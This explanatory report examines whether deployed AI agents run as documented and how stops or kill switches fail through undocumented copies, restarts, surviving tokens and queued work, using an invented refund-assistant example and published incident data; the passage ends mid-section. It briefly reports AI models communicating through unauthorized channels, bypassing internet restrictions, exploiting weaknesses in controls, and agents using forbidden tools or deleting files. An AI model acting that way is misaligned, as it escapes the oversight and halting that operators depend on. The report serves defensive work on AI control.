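# Whether deployed AI systems run as documented, and whether they can be stopped

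## What is the difference between a documented and a running AI system, and why does a stop depend on it?

A deployed AI system consists of an AI model and the software, machines, accounts and network links that put it to work. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities for AI safety, defines a model as a program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system as one or more models combined with other components into an application that people can use. An AI agent works with little or no human oversight. It plans, takes many steps towards a goal and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or handing tasks to other agents.

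Operators keep records of these systems: diagrams, inventories, settings files, and the system cards in which developers report a model's abilities and safety tests. The *documented configuration* is the set of parts and connections in those records. The *running configuration*, which engineers also call the as-built system, is the set of parts actually running at a given moment and the connections between them.

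The difference matters most in an emergency. A *stop*, or kill switch, is any means by which people halt an AI system from outside, whether by ending one session or shutting down every copy. Whoever designs a stop has to know what there is to halt, and usually learns this from the system's records. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means of halting them, as IT Brew reported in *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

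An AI agent's work runs across models, tools, cloud services and several companies at once, so stopping it at one of those points may leave it running at another. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that "switch" is therefore a misleading word for AI agents, because it suggests one device with two positions, like the red button that stops an escalator.

### The parts of a deployment

An ordinary commercial assistant that answers customers and issues refunds has at least nine kinds of part, and operators normally describe them in different places.

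| Part | What it is | Where operators normally describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A saved version of a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) that a machine can load and run | Model registry, system card |
| Serving copy | One loaded instance of a checkpoint, answering requests | Deployment file |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of anything a user types | Prompt file in the code repository |
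| Harness | The software that connects a model to tools, files and accounts and carries out the actions it chooses | Source code, architecture diagram |
| Credentials | Passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services | Access register |
| Tools | Programs and services that the harness can call, such as a search engine or a payment system | Tool list |
| Job queues and schedules | Work waiting its turn, or set for a later time | Scheduler settings |
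| Network rules | Limits on which machines may exchange data | Firewall settings, network diagram |
| Monitoring | Logs, dashboards and alarms | Alert settings, operating manual |

Definitions of the harness vary. The definition in the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) is wider than the one in the table and includes workflows, controls, data and operating environments. A 2026 update from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, equates the harness with the orchestration layer around one or more models, including the coordination of several agents. The instruction "shut down the harness" in a stop plan therefore covers more at some firms than at others.

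On any of these definitions, the harness turns the model's output into action. A model asked to send an email only emits a request, and a program with access to the account sends the email. Perez concludes that people can halt the system at that program, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. Telling the model to stop is much weaker. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* says that even a convincing instruction is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools.

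No single document covers all nine rows. The *inventory* lists the models, checkpoints, agents, credentials and connections that an operator believes it has, and someone has to assemble it from the other records. This is harder when a system includes parts from several companies. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products, found that most use a model from one of a few large developers, with scaffolding and orchestration layers on top. A firm that builds on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the serving copies underneath and has to trust the supplier's documents.

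*KYA* (2026), a proposal for tracking the settings of AI agents, lists 18 fields that affect an agent's policy, including the system prompt, tools, model and access level. Even a one-line edit to the system prompt changes that policy and, according to the paper, leaves no trace in software that monitors only the agent's actions.

### How the records and the system come apart

*Configuration drift* is the growth of differences between the documented and the running configuration as changes accumulate. Cloud engineers know it well because many of them build systems from text files that define every server and connection, a practice called infrastructure as code. *Mitigating configuration drift in infrastructure-as-code systems* (Pohjola, 2025) reports that when the environment no longer matches its definition, operators see less of what they run and are less certain about it. HashiCorp's *How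 drift detection helps maintain a secure infrastructure* explains that people keep changing infrastructure as goals shift and unexpected events occur, and some of the changes never reach the file. HashiCorp has a commercial interest because it sells tools to address drift, but the mechanism is hardly in dispute.

(Machine-learning engineers also speak of drift when a model's data or behaviour shifts over time. The two meanings touch at one point. An operator can freeze every setting it owns and still find itself running a changed system, because the supplier altered the model or a connected tool began to work differently. *KYA* sets both kinds of change outside what its own checks cover.)

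Strictly speaking, a system can drift only from a document that was once accurate, and some documents were wrong from the start. For example, a diagram may show a test environment with no route to the internet when the person who set up the firewall left one open on the first day. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) lists misconfigured network boundaries among the failures revealed by recent incidents during AI testing. A log of later changes will not expose this kind of error, because no change caused it.

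A mismatch can also arise when every entry is correct but a person or agent uses a part in a way its designers did not foresee. Lu's example is a shared package service, a server from which programs fetch software libraries. An agent that is allowed to run commands uploads a message to the server and another agent reads it, so two agents that should have worked separately can now communicate. Something broadly similar has happened in practice. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that models under test in July had "communicated through unauthorized channels". Checking the inventory part by part would not reveal the mismatch, because the package service is listed with the correct name and settings and only the connection between the agents is missing.

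Engineers outside computing call the work of preventing all this *configuration management*. The US Department of Energy first issued a standard on it in 1993, for operating nuclear facilities. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Configuration Management* (2003) defines it as a disciplined process for establishing and documenting a facility's design requirements and physical configuration, and for keeping them consistent with each other and with the documentation. The current edition, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Configuration Management* (2016), adds that the consistency must last for the life of the facility, "particularly as changes are being made".

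Two features of the nuclear standard carry over to AI fairly well. First, it provides for physical configuration assessments and walkdowns, in which staff inspect the equipment itself rather than relying on documents alone. Second, under the standard, operators should also consider controlling equipment that is only near important equipment, because changing it may harm the important equipment. A package service shared by several AI agents poses the same kind of risk.

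The comparison with a reactor holds less well for the pace of change. A drawing of a pipe stays correct until somebody cuts the pipe, whereas a cloud deployment may start and stop copies of a model many times a day, and some agents create sub-agents of their own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that operators cannot always see these sub-agents. It advises operators to keep a trusted registry of agents and periodically reconcile it against the agents actually running. This is the software equivalent of a walkdown, but the guidance gives no interval, and one that suits a reactor would be far too long here.

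### Pausing, shutting down, and the safe state

People use the word "stop" for several interventions that leave different things running. *Pausing* a system freezes it with its memory and permissions intact, so it can resume where it left off. *Overriding* it replaces one of its decisions, for example by blocking a refund, while it carries on with the rest. *Rolling back* returns it to an earlier checkpoint, prompt or version of the harness that behaved well. This requires an accurate record of the earlier version, and it does not reverse refunds already paid.

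*Suspending access* cuts a connection, so that users lose the model or the model loses its tools. Perez distinguishes a soft stop, which takes away an agent's permissions or tools, from a hard stop, which revokes its identity and authorisations altogether. He also recounts how, on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone and finished restoring access on July 1.

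*Full shutdown* ends every copy and disables whatever could start one again. The term is still ambiguous, because an operator may end every copy it runs while other firms keep running the same model. *AI's kill switch*, a Gulf News opinion piece for businesses, advises readers to distinguish the two cases.

A halted system can also still be unsafe. A *safe state* is one in which the halted system and the processes that depend on it do no further harm. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez observes that the Act leaves open what counts as one. He compares the problem to a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release that operators were trying to prevent. Lu describes a software equivalent, in which a program starts a task as soon as it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent.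 Stopping the agent before this program therefore sets off the task. Lu adds that if other people rely on the agent's service, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. For the refund assistant, a safe state would mean at least that no payment is left half-finished and that customers can reach a human being.

### What a stop leaves running

The relation between records and stops fits in a few symbols. Let R be the set of components that are running when someone orders a stop, and S the set of components that the stop reaches. Whatever belongs to R and not to S keeps running; call it R − S. Now let D be the set of components in the documents. If the designers of the stop work from the documents alone, S lies wholly inside D, and it follows that

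R − D ⊆ R − S

A stop based on the documents leaves every undocumented component running, even if the whole *stop path* works. The stop path is the chain of people, software, permissions and network links through which a stop takes effect. If part of it fails, documented components may keep running too.

Suppose the refund assistant's inventory lists 40 serving copies, but 44 are running. One of the unlisted copies is in a test account that the inventory's author overlooked. An engineer added two more by hand on a busy weekend and forgot them, and an analyst started the fourth on a service the company had bought for data analysis. When the assistant begins paying refunds to the wrong people, the operator runs a script that stops every listed copy, and the screen shows 40 of 40 halted. The other four keep taking requests from the shared queue at 30 a minute each, so they handle 7,200 in the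 next hour.

Comparing totals can understate the number of unlisted copies. If 40 copies are listed and 44 are running, exactly four are unlisted only if all 40 listed copies are still running. If the company had retired five of them without updating the list, 35 listed copies and nine unlisted ones would be running, and the totals would be the same. The operator has to match running copies to the list one by one.

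Serving copies are also only part of R. *Residual activity* is whatever the system or its earlier instructions go on doing after people have reported a stop complete, and much of it needs no model. Lu lists work that the agent delegated to another agent, actions it scheduled for later, programs it launched that now run independently, and saved instructions that may restart the work. Lu proposes recording each piece of work as an agent starts it, which makes S depend on another document. If those records have gaps, operators may have to stop unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones.

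An operator can avoid relying on the inventory by targeting something the copies share. If all 44 use one credential to pay refunds, revoking it at the payment service stops every copy from paying them, including the four unlisted ones, though the copies can still produce text. According to the Gulf News piece, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly suggested in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the machines running their models. This is an improvement, but the operator still needs a record showing that all 44 copies use that credential. If the analyst's copy uses the analyst's own key, it can keep paying refunds. The guidance from the Australian agency and its partners goes further, advising operators to deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry. An unlisted copy then has no access from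 the start, at least at services that check the registry.

The software that runs an agent also limits where the agent can be stopped. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design that can stop an agent at any of seven points in its work, but states that this depends on the underlying software exposing a control at each point. If the software exposes only one, the design provides a fraction of the protection and cannot add the missing controls. Monitoring does not replace them. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) excludes from its definition of intervention any system that observes failures but cannot alter what the agent is doing. A component can therefore appear in the inventory and on the dashboard and still lie outside S.

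The inventory omits the four strays, so the operator of the refund assistant needs other evidence to find them. One source is *attestation*, a signed statement from hardware about what software was loaded on a machine. Another is a *stop drill*, a planned exercise in which people use the stop on a working system and measure its effect. A drill would reveal the strays because refunds would keep going out after the screen showed 40 of 40.

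## What must happen for a stop to work, and where does a mismatch break it?

Stopping the refund assistant takes ten steps, from noticing that something is wrong to confirming that the assistant has stopped. Each step relies on a fact about the deployment, which staff normally take from a record.

| Step | Fact it relies on | Result if the record is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the behaviour | Which components send logs, and who receives the alarms | A copy misbehaves and no alarm sounds |
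| 2. Trace it to a system | Which key, address or identity belongs to which agent | Staff halt the wrong agent |
| 3. Find someone with authority | Who may order a stop, and how to reach them | Staff wait for a person who has left the company |
| 4. Deliver the command | Where each copy runs, and which control server it takes commands from | Some copies never receive the command |
| 5. End inference (the computing of the model's answers) | Which models the harness can call | The harness switches to another model |
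| 6. End the harness loop | Which machines run the harness | The loop waits, and resumes when a model answers |
| 7. Revoke credentials | Which keys and tokens each copy holds, and how long they last | A copy keeps paying refunds with a key that nobody revoked |
| 8. Cancel queued jobs and child agents | Which services hold accepted work, and which agents started others | Work continues without the agent that ordered it |
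| 9. Prevent restart | Which software or schedule starts new copies | New copies replace the old ones |
| 10. Confirm | Which evidence comes from outside the halted system | The screen shows success while refunds go out |

People tend to think of the steps in this order, but it is not always the safest order to carry them out. For example, staff should disable restarts before they end any process, or they may have to end every process twice.

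### Noticing, tracing and deciding

On August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that build or run autonomous agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI systems acted without authorisation, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Much of the advice is relevant to the early steps of a stop. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, operators should be able to examine an agent's activity both in near real time and afterwards. They should combine transcripts of its actions with access logs, network traffic and the logs of proxies, which are servers that pass requests on.

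These records miss different things. A transcript reaches the company's log only if someone set up the harness to send it there. The analyst's copy of the refund assistant sends none, so a dashboard built on transcripts can't show problems with that copy. The payment service records every refund request it receives, including those from the analyst's copy. An alarm that counts refunds there covers all 44 copies, including four that nobody has listed.

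How much time people have to notice a problem depends on how much autonomy they gave the agent. NCSC distinguishes between agents whose actions a person approves in advance, those a person watches and can interrupt, and those that work with no human review. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, considers this choice the best part of the advice because it determines how strong every other control must be. The setting in use can also drift from the documented one. For example, a system card may say that a person must approve every refund an assistant makes, while the running harness automatically approves anything under £50 because someone wanted to clear a backlog. A person who is only watching may also be too slow to intervene, because agents can act faster than people can review their actions, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing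 Agentic AI Use* noted when discussing earlier NCSC advice.

Tracing the behaviour to a system depends on identities. NCSC recommends giving each agent a unique identity, distinct from those of human users. Giving all 44 copies one shared credential is a shortcut that lets an operator stop every refund by revoking it, but the operator then can't tell from the payment log which copy made a payment. A reasonable compromise is to give each copy its own identity within a group that the operator can disable as a whole. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert gave IT Brew similar advice, which was to sort agents into small groups, assign each workload an identity and use the cloud platform's own controls to revoke access.

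Outsiders are sometimes the first to notice a problem with an agent, so NCSC encourages operators to make their agents easy to attribute, for instance by using internet addresses that support a reverse lookup. This lets the recipient of a connection look up the name registered to the address it came from. If that name leads to a team that has since disbanded, the outsider's complaint goes unread and the agent keeps running.

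Someone then has to decide to stop the agent. NCSC wants named people or groups to be responsible for agent activity in higher-risk uses. IT Brew notes that when a supplier has embedded an agent in business software, it may be unclear whether the supplier or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to stop it. Even inside one company, the engineer on call may be able to halt refunds but not have permission to do so. NCSC suggests that firms first run autonomous experiments during office hours, which helps because the people with permission are then at work.

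A stop command can reach the copies in two ways. A control server can send it to every address on its list, but unlisted copies won't receive it. Or each copy can check a shared flag at intervals, which also covers unlisted copies if they run the same code, though the delay may be as long as the interval. Neither method reaches a copy that has lost its connection. Designers can handle this with a *lease*, a permission to work that lapses after, say, one minute unless a control server renews it, so a copy that loses contact halts when its lease lapses. An old version of the harness may not enforce the lease, so the operator still has to know which version each copy runs.

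Software on customers' own devices is harder to reach. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that a remote stop requires remote access to the device, and that the customer may have altered the device to block it.

### Cutting the agent off from its model

An agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and the history, the model returns a request for an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the history. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agentic systems as fundamentally reliant on a model to interpret the state of the world. If the operator cuts the link to the model, the harness receives no further requests for action.

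NCSC says that operators should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately, and that ending the AI process may not be enough. Turner reports that NCSC recommends controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure running the model. Interrupting that communication prevents new decisions, while restricting network access keeps the harness from carrying out decisions it has already received and keeps any program the agent launched earlier from reaching other systems.

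If the harness and the model run on the same machine, there is no network link between them to cut, so staff have to halt the whole machine or find the right process on it. This is presumably why NCSC advises separating agent execution, supporting infrastructure and inference services where possible, advice that Infosecurity Magazine also reports. NCSC's four levels of network restriction range from unrestricted access to no external access with a locally hosted model. An operator at the strictest level can still follow the advice on separation by putting the model on its own machine inside the closed network and connecting it to the harness through a link the operator controls.

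The most important configuration detail here is the list of models a harness can call. As Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explained in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, a harness that loses its connection to OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, then to a model on a private cloud, then to a Chinese model. Companies often set up such fallbacks so that an outage at one supplier does not interrupt their service. The harness can't distinguish an emergency stop at the first supplier from an outage, so the stop triggers the fallback.

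Nguyen concludes that people must shut down the harness itself, and that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee success, because a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere. That is plausible for a harness that somebody has copied to machines beyond the operator's control, but it overstates the difficulty for a company's own assistant, whose network and accounts the company controls. In the same article, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says that a stop "could be trivially easy" at the level of a building or data centre. NCSC recommends denying connections by default and permitting only those on an *allowlist*. If the refund assistant's allowlist contains only one supplier, the assistant cannot fall back to another. But the allowlist does not apply to the analyst's copy, which runs on a service outside the company's network.

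If inference is stopped but the harness is not, the harness keeps retrying. When an engineer restores the model connection the next morning, the harness sends the old history and resumes where it left off, possibly halfway through the refund that caused the alarm. A stop should not depend on the model's cooperation, partly because, as NCSC warns, a long-running agent may lose important instructions when its software compresses earlier history to save space.

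### Software that restarts what people kill

Large deployments rely on *orchestration software*, which starts, places and replaces copies of a program across many machines. Kubernetes is a widely used example. The operator writes a file declaring how many copies should exist, such as 40. A program called a controller then repeatedly compares the declared number with the actual number, starting copies if there are too few and ending some if there are too many.

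This keeps a service running when machines fail, but it also undoes a stop that only kills processes. If a script kills 40 processes, the controller finds zero copies where the file specifies 40 and starts 40 new ones, because it cannot distinguish an emergency stop from 40 crashes. The script may still report success, since every process on its list has ended and the replacements have new identifiers.

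The right command changes the declared number of copies to zero, after which the controller ends the copies and does not restart them. This change may be reversed, because many companies keep the declaration in a code repository and run a second program that compares the repository with the live system and undoes any difference. Companies install such programs to correct configuration drift. If staff set the number to zero only in the live system, the program treats the emergency stop as drift and restores the 40 copies. Staff must therefore know that the program exists, and either make the change in the repository or suspend the program first.

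Setting the declared number to zero may not stop the four unlisted copies. If the engineer started her two directly on a server, no controller counts them, so the change has no effect on them. The copy in the test account may have its own declaration that still calls for one copy.

A schedule may also start a new copy every night. Some cloud services start one whenever a message arrives, so messages waiting in a queue restart the assistant without any human action. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) observes that AI systems run across many data centres, with backup systems that preserve workloads during an outage. Cutting the power at one site may therefore move the work to another.

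### Access tokens that outlive a revoked credential

A program usually sends its main credential once to a login service and receives an *access token*, a digital pass that expires, often after about an hour. It then attaches the token, instead of the credential, to each request.

The service that receives a token can check it in two ways. It can query the login service each time to confirm that the token is still valid, so revoking the token takes effect almost at once. Or it can verify the login service's digital signature and the expiry time itself, which is faster and keeps working if the login service is down. A service that uses the second method does not detect a revocation, so it accepts the token until the expiry time, even if staff disabled the credential behind it 50 minutes earlier.

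If tokens last for a time L, a copy that obtained one just before its credential was revoked can use it for about L longer. Across many copies that renewed at different times, the average remaining time is about L/2. Revoking only the token achieves even less, since the copy can use the credential to get a new token.

NCSC advises giving credentials the shortest viable lifetime, but shorter lifetimes make a deployment more dependent on its login service. With five-minute tokens instead of one-hour tokens, every copy of the agent contacts that service twelve times as often, and an outage there interrupts the whole deployment within five minutes. NCSC also suggests a proxy that adds credentials to requests, so that the agent never holds them. The operator can then block refunds at the proxy without waiting for credentials to expire. This seems the better solution where it is available, but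 an undocumented direct route to the payment service would bypass it.

Like tokens, API keys (passwords for programs), SSH keys (which open remote sessions on servers) and sessions that are already open can provide lasting access. NCSC counts all three as part of an agent's potential "blast radius", the extent of the damage it could do. A key may have no expiry date. Removing an SSH key from a server prevents new sessions but normally leaves existing ones open, so staff have to close those separately.

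### Work that other services have already accepted

Gulf News describes an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop.

Killing a copy of a service does not stop work it has already handed to another service. The sender puts a message in a queue and receives an acknowledgement, and from then on the receiving service is responsible for the message. To withdraw it, staff need to know which service holds it, whether that service offers a cancel command, and the message's identifier. If the identifier existed only in the memory of the copy they just killed, they have to search for it.

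Halting a copy can cause another copy to redo its work. In many queues, when a copy takes a message, the queue hides it from the other copies until the first copy finishes and deletes it. If that copy is halted first, the message reappears after a time limit and another copy takes it. When staff halt the 40 listed copies of the refund assistant, the messages those copies were handling return to the queue, where the four unlisted copies can pick them up. If a halted copy had sent a refund but not yet deleted the message, the customer may be refunded twice, unless the payment service recognises the repeat.

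When an agent has started child agents, the order in which staff end them matters. If staff end the children first, the parent may treat this as a failure and start replacements. If they end the parent first, the children may keep running, and the only record of them may be lost. It is safer to freeze the parent, read the list of agents it started, end those, and then end the parent. This works unless the children started agents of their own without recording them.

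### A stop channel that shares something with its target

A stop may depend on the same machines and networks it has to shut down. For example, if the stop command travels over the refund assistant's network and the team cuts that network before the command reaches every copy, the remaining copies will keep doing whatever they can do locally. If the team disables the login service to invalidate every token at once, staff will also lose access to the control panel if they log in to it through that service.

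An agent could also interfere with a shared channel. NCSC warns that agents may discover and exploit weaknesses in technical controls, as OpenAI models did in July 2026 when they bypassed their internet restrictions. A stop channel therefore needs its own network route and credentials, which no agent can use.

The documents may show two stop channels as independent when they are not. Suppose each channel fails on 1 in 100 occasions. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together on 1 in 10,000 occasions, which is the figure in the safety file. But if both channels need the same login service, and that service is down on 1 in 200 occasions, the stop fails at least 50 times as often as the file states. A diagram of the two channels shows this dependence only if it includes the login service.

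### The refund assistant, minute by minute

Some invented numbers for the 44-copy deployment show how these delays compare. A faulty change takes effect at 14:00. Each copy handles 30 requests a minute, and after the change one of those 30 produces a wrong refund, so the 44 copies send 44 wrong refunds a minute to the payment service. Tokens last 60 minutes. Three of the unlisted copies use the assistant's shared credential, and the analyst's copy uses the analyst's own key, which does not expire.

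| Time | Event | Wrong refunds sent since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The fault begins | – |
| 14:25 | An alarm sounds | 1,100 |
| 14:35 | Staff trace the refunds to the assistant | 440 |
| 14:55 | The head of payments orders a stop | 880 |
| 14:57 | All 40 listed copies have halted, and staff have revoked the shared credential | 88 |
| 15:57 | The last token expires | 240 |
| 17:57 | Staff find the analyst's copy and end it | 120 |

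The total is 2,868. Write *r* for the number of wrong refunds per copy per minute and *N* for the number of running copies. Let *u* be the number of unlisted copies that hold a token of lifetime *L*, and *k* the number with keys that do not expire, which take a time *F* to find after the stop. Then the number of wrong refunds is at most

r × [N × (notice + trace + decide + deliver) + u × L + k × F]

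which here is 1 × [44 × (25 + 10 + 20 + 2) + 3 × 60 + 1 × 180]. The expression gives a maximum because it assumes that every token was new at the moment of revocation and that no listed copy halted before 14:57.

The system issued 2,420 of the 2,868 refunds, or 84 percent, while people were noticing the problem, tracing it and deciding what to do. It issued 1,100 of those before anyone noticed, and only 88 refunds while the stop command was being sent. Halving the token lifetime would prevent 90 refunds and halving the detection delay would prevent 550, so this company should probably spend its money on alarms first.

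That ranking depends on the numbers, and it reverses if the company responds faster. Suppose an automatic alarm identifies the assistant within one minute, and an engineer with permission to act orders the stop two minutes later. If delivery takes another two minutes, the listed and unlisted copies together send 220 wrong refunds before the stop. The unlisted copies still send up to 360 after it, which is now 62 percent of the total. As a company's people respond faster, errors in its records cause a larger share of the damage. The number of wrong refunds from the analyst's copy also has no upper limit. If the stop happens on a Friday and nobody looks for copies that are still running, that single copy will have sent more wrong refunds by Sunday morning than all 44 copies sent before the stop.

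If staff had killed the 40 processes without changing the declared number, the orchestration software would have replaced them. If the shared credential had still been in force, the new copies would have sent another 40 wrong refunds a minute while the screen showed 40 of 40 halted. Revoking the credential would have prevented those refunds, because the copies could not have obtained the tokens they needed to pay anyone.

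Queued work also affects how much a stop can prevent. Suppose the payment service holds each refund for 30 minutes before paying it. At 14:57 it has paid the 1,188 wrong refunds that arrived before 14:27, and the other 1,320 are waiting. Unless someone knows about the hold and freezes outgoing payments, those 1,320 will be paid over the next half hour, after the team has reported the stop complete. A freeze at 14:57 would block them, along with the 360 from the unlisted copies. A freeze at 14:25, when the alarm sounded, would have prevented every wrong payment, because the first was not due until 14:30. For this company, the most valuable entry in the records would have been the 30-minute hold, together with a rule allowing the engineer on call to freeze payments without waiting for the head of payments.

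The same timers determine how long staff must watch before they can confirm a stop. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The team should count refunds at the payment service and check that the count stays at zero for longer than the longest token lifetime and past the next scheduled job. In the example, a check at 14:58 would have shown refund requests still arriving from four copies, one of them with an unfamiliar key, about three hours before anyone found it.

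### What an abrupt stop costs

A stop also ends useful work. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish trade article on the views of the security company Check Point, mentions that an agent may leave software migrations, customer requests and reports unfinished. A half-finished migration can be worse than none because some records may be in the old system and others in the new one, with no program keeping them in sync.

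The damage can spread to services that rely on the agent. The Indian Express, discussing abrupt shutdowns, notes that power grids and financial systems are closely interconnected. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that suddenly losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight, and that using a switch too aggressively could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. These are vendors' opinions, not measurements, but the refund assistant shows how such damage could happen. Suppose the warehouse software uses the assistant to check whether a returned parcel is suspicious, and treats no answer as a "no". Stopping the assistant then switches off the warehouse's fraud check. The people who ordered the stop could have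 prevented this only if they had a record showing that the warehouse relied on the assistant.

Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort. It accepts that an agent under an attacker's control needs an immediate and automatic stop, but considers it far more common for an agent to pursue its assigned task too stubbornly and, when blocked, use a forbidden tool or delete files. For this problem it proposes *steering*, in which software compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous ones and offers a safe alternative. In its own experiments, steering prevented attacks about as well as simply blocking dangerous actions did, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no protection. Check Point also warns that users will look for ways around security software that interrupts work too readily.

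The last point is a good one, since a workaround adds another connection that no document lists. The experiments are weaker evidence, because Check Point ran them itself in a research setting. Like a stop that relies on the inventory, steering would also miss the analyst's copy, because it can correct only the actions that pass through it and the copy would send its refunds directly.

The harm a stop can cause is a reason to prefer a narrow stop, such as freezing payments, over a broad one, such as cutting off the whole data centre. But a narrow stop needs better records. Staff can cut off a data centre without knowing what runs inside it, whereas they must know which copies, keys and queues are involved to halt only the faulty refunds. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, a broad stop it made because it lacked the information for a narrow one. Customers in the UK lost access without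 warning, according to Mondaq.

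## How often do AI systems differ from their documentation?

Nobody appears to have published a measured rate. The available evidence covers three narrower questions that people often treat as one: whether a system has documentation, whether that documentation is accurate, and whether operators believe they could stop the system. The answers can differ for a single deployment. For example, the company with the refund assistant has an inventory, but it omits four copies, and before the fault its managers would probably have told a pollster that they could halt the assistant in minutes.

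### What developers publish about their agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed count in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They selected 30 widely used products that need little human supervision and no programming skill to set up, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They tried to fill in 45 fields for each product, ranging from its price to its emergency stop, or 1,350 entries in all. The entries describe the products as of December 31, 2025.

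The researchers used only public material, such as manuals, websites, demonstrations and company policies, and did not test how any agent behaved. They sent each developer its draft entries and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23 percent responded, and the researchers count substantive comments for 4 of the 30.

The AI Agent Index has no information for 227 of its 1,350 entries, or 17 percent. In the eight fields on safety and testing, the share is 56 percent (135 of 240). Within those fields, it is highest for enterprise agents, which businesses build into their own processes, at 66 percent, compared with 44 percent for chat products. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no results from their own safety tests. According to the index's website, 13 of the agents show frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four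 of those.

Published information about monitoring is also patchy. Ten agents show users a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, and six show a summary of the reasoning without the tool calls. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users when they reach a limit. For many enterprise agents, it is unclear from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n have none, although they act autonomously. The paper gives no breakdown for the other six. On some enterprise platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so a customer with one faulty agent has to stop the others too.

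A system may have a stop control that its public documentation doesn't mention. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they confirmed that a feature does not exist. They may have missed a stop control described in a manual for paying customers, or in a language other than English or Mandarin. Alibaba and n8n also publish the source code of their harnesses. The researchers read the documentation but not the code, which could contain an undocumented stop function. Anyone who runs that code on their own machine can always end the process.

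Customers are still worse off when a control is undocumented, because they cannot plan to use something they don't know exists. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, can start automatically when a database changes and work in the background without approval. A customer who has no instructions for stopping an agent has to work out how while it runs.

The researchers did not test any of the 20 documented stops, so the documentation does not prove that they work. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, and its entry records that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time. That describes a user ending a session, but does not cover what happens to a program the agent launched earlier.

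In one case the paper compares a company's documents with its system's behaviour. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser, publishes the names that its web crawlers give to websites. The network company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers with generic names to get around blocks. A website owner who had blocked only the published names would have missed these crawlers, much as an operator's script misses an unlisted copy.

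### Production systems that departed from the intended configuration

Developers seldom explain such faults in public. One exception is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), in which the company says it does not usually share so much technical detail. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave shorter explanations of two incidents involving Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Engadget covered them in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) and *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

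| Fault | Intended state | Actual state | Time to discovery or repair | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from August 5, 2025 | Ordinary requests go to ordinary servers | Some went to servers set up for much longer texts | Investigation began in late August, first fix on September 4 | Corrected routing |
| Anthropic, from August 25, 2025 | The model picks words that fit the context | A misconfiguration sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | 8 days | Reversed the change, added tests for odd characters |
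| Anthropic, from August 25 or 26, 2025 (its report gives both dates) | The likeliest next word is always a candidate | A compiler fault sometimes dropped it | About 9 days for one model, 18 for another | Reversed the change, switched to an exact calculation |
| xAI, May 14, 2025 | Staff review every change to the prompt | The prompt contained an unreviewed instruction on a political topic | Hours | Published the prompts, tightened checks, set up a round-the-clock team |
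| xAI, July 7, 2025 | Grok follows current instructions | A code update brought back old ones | Noticed next morning, disabled after 16 hours | Removed the old code, published the new prompt |

Anthropic's routing fault at first sent 0.8 percent of requests to its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong kind of server. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally misrouted more requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16 percent. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted, and their later messages tended to go to the same server.

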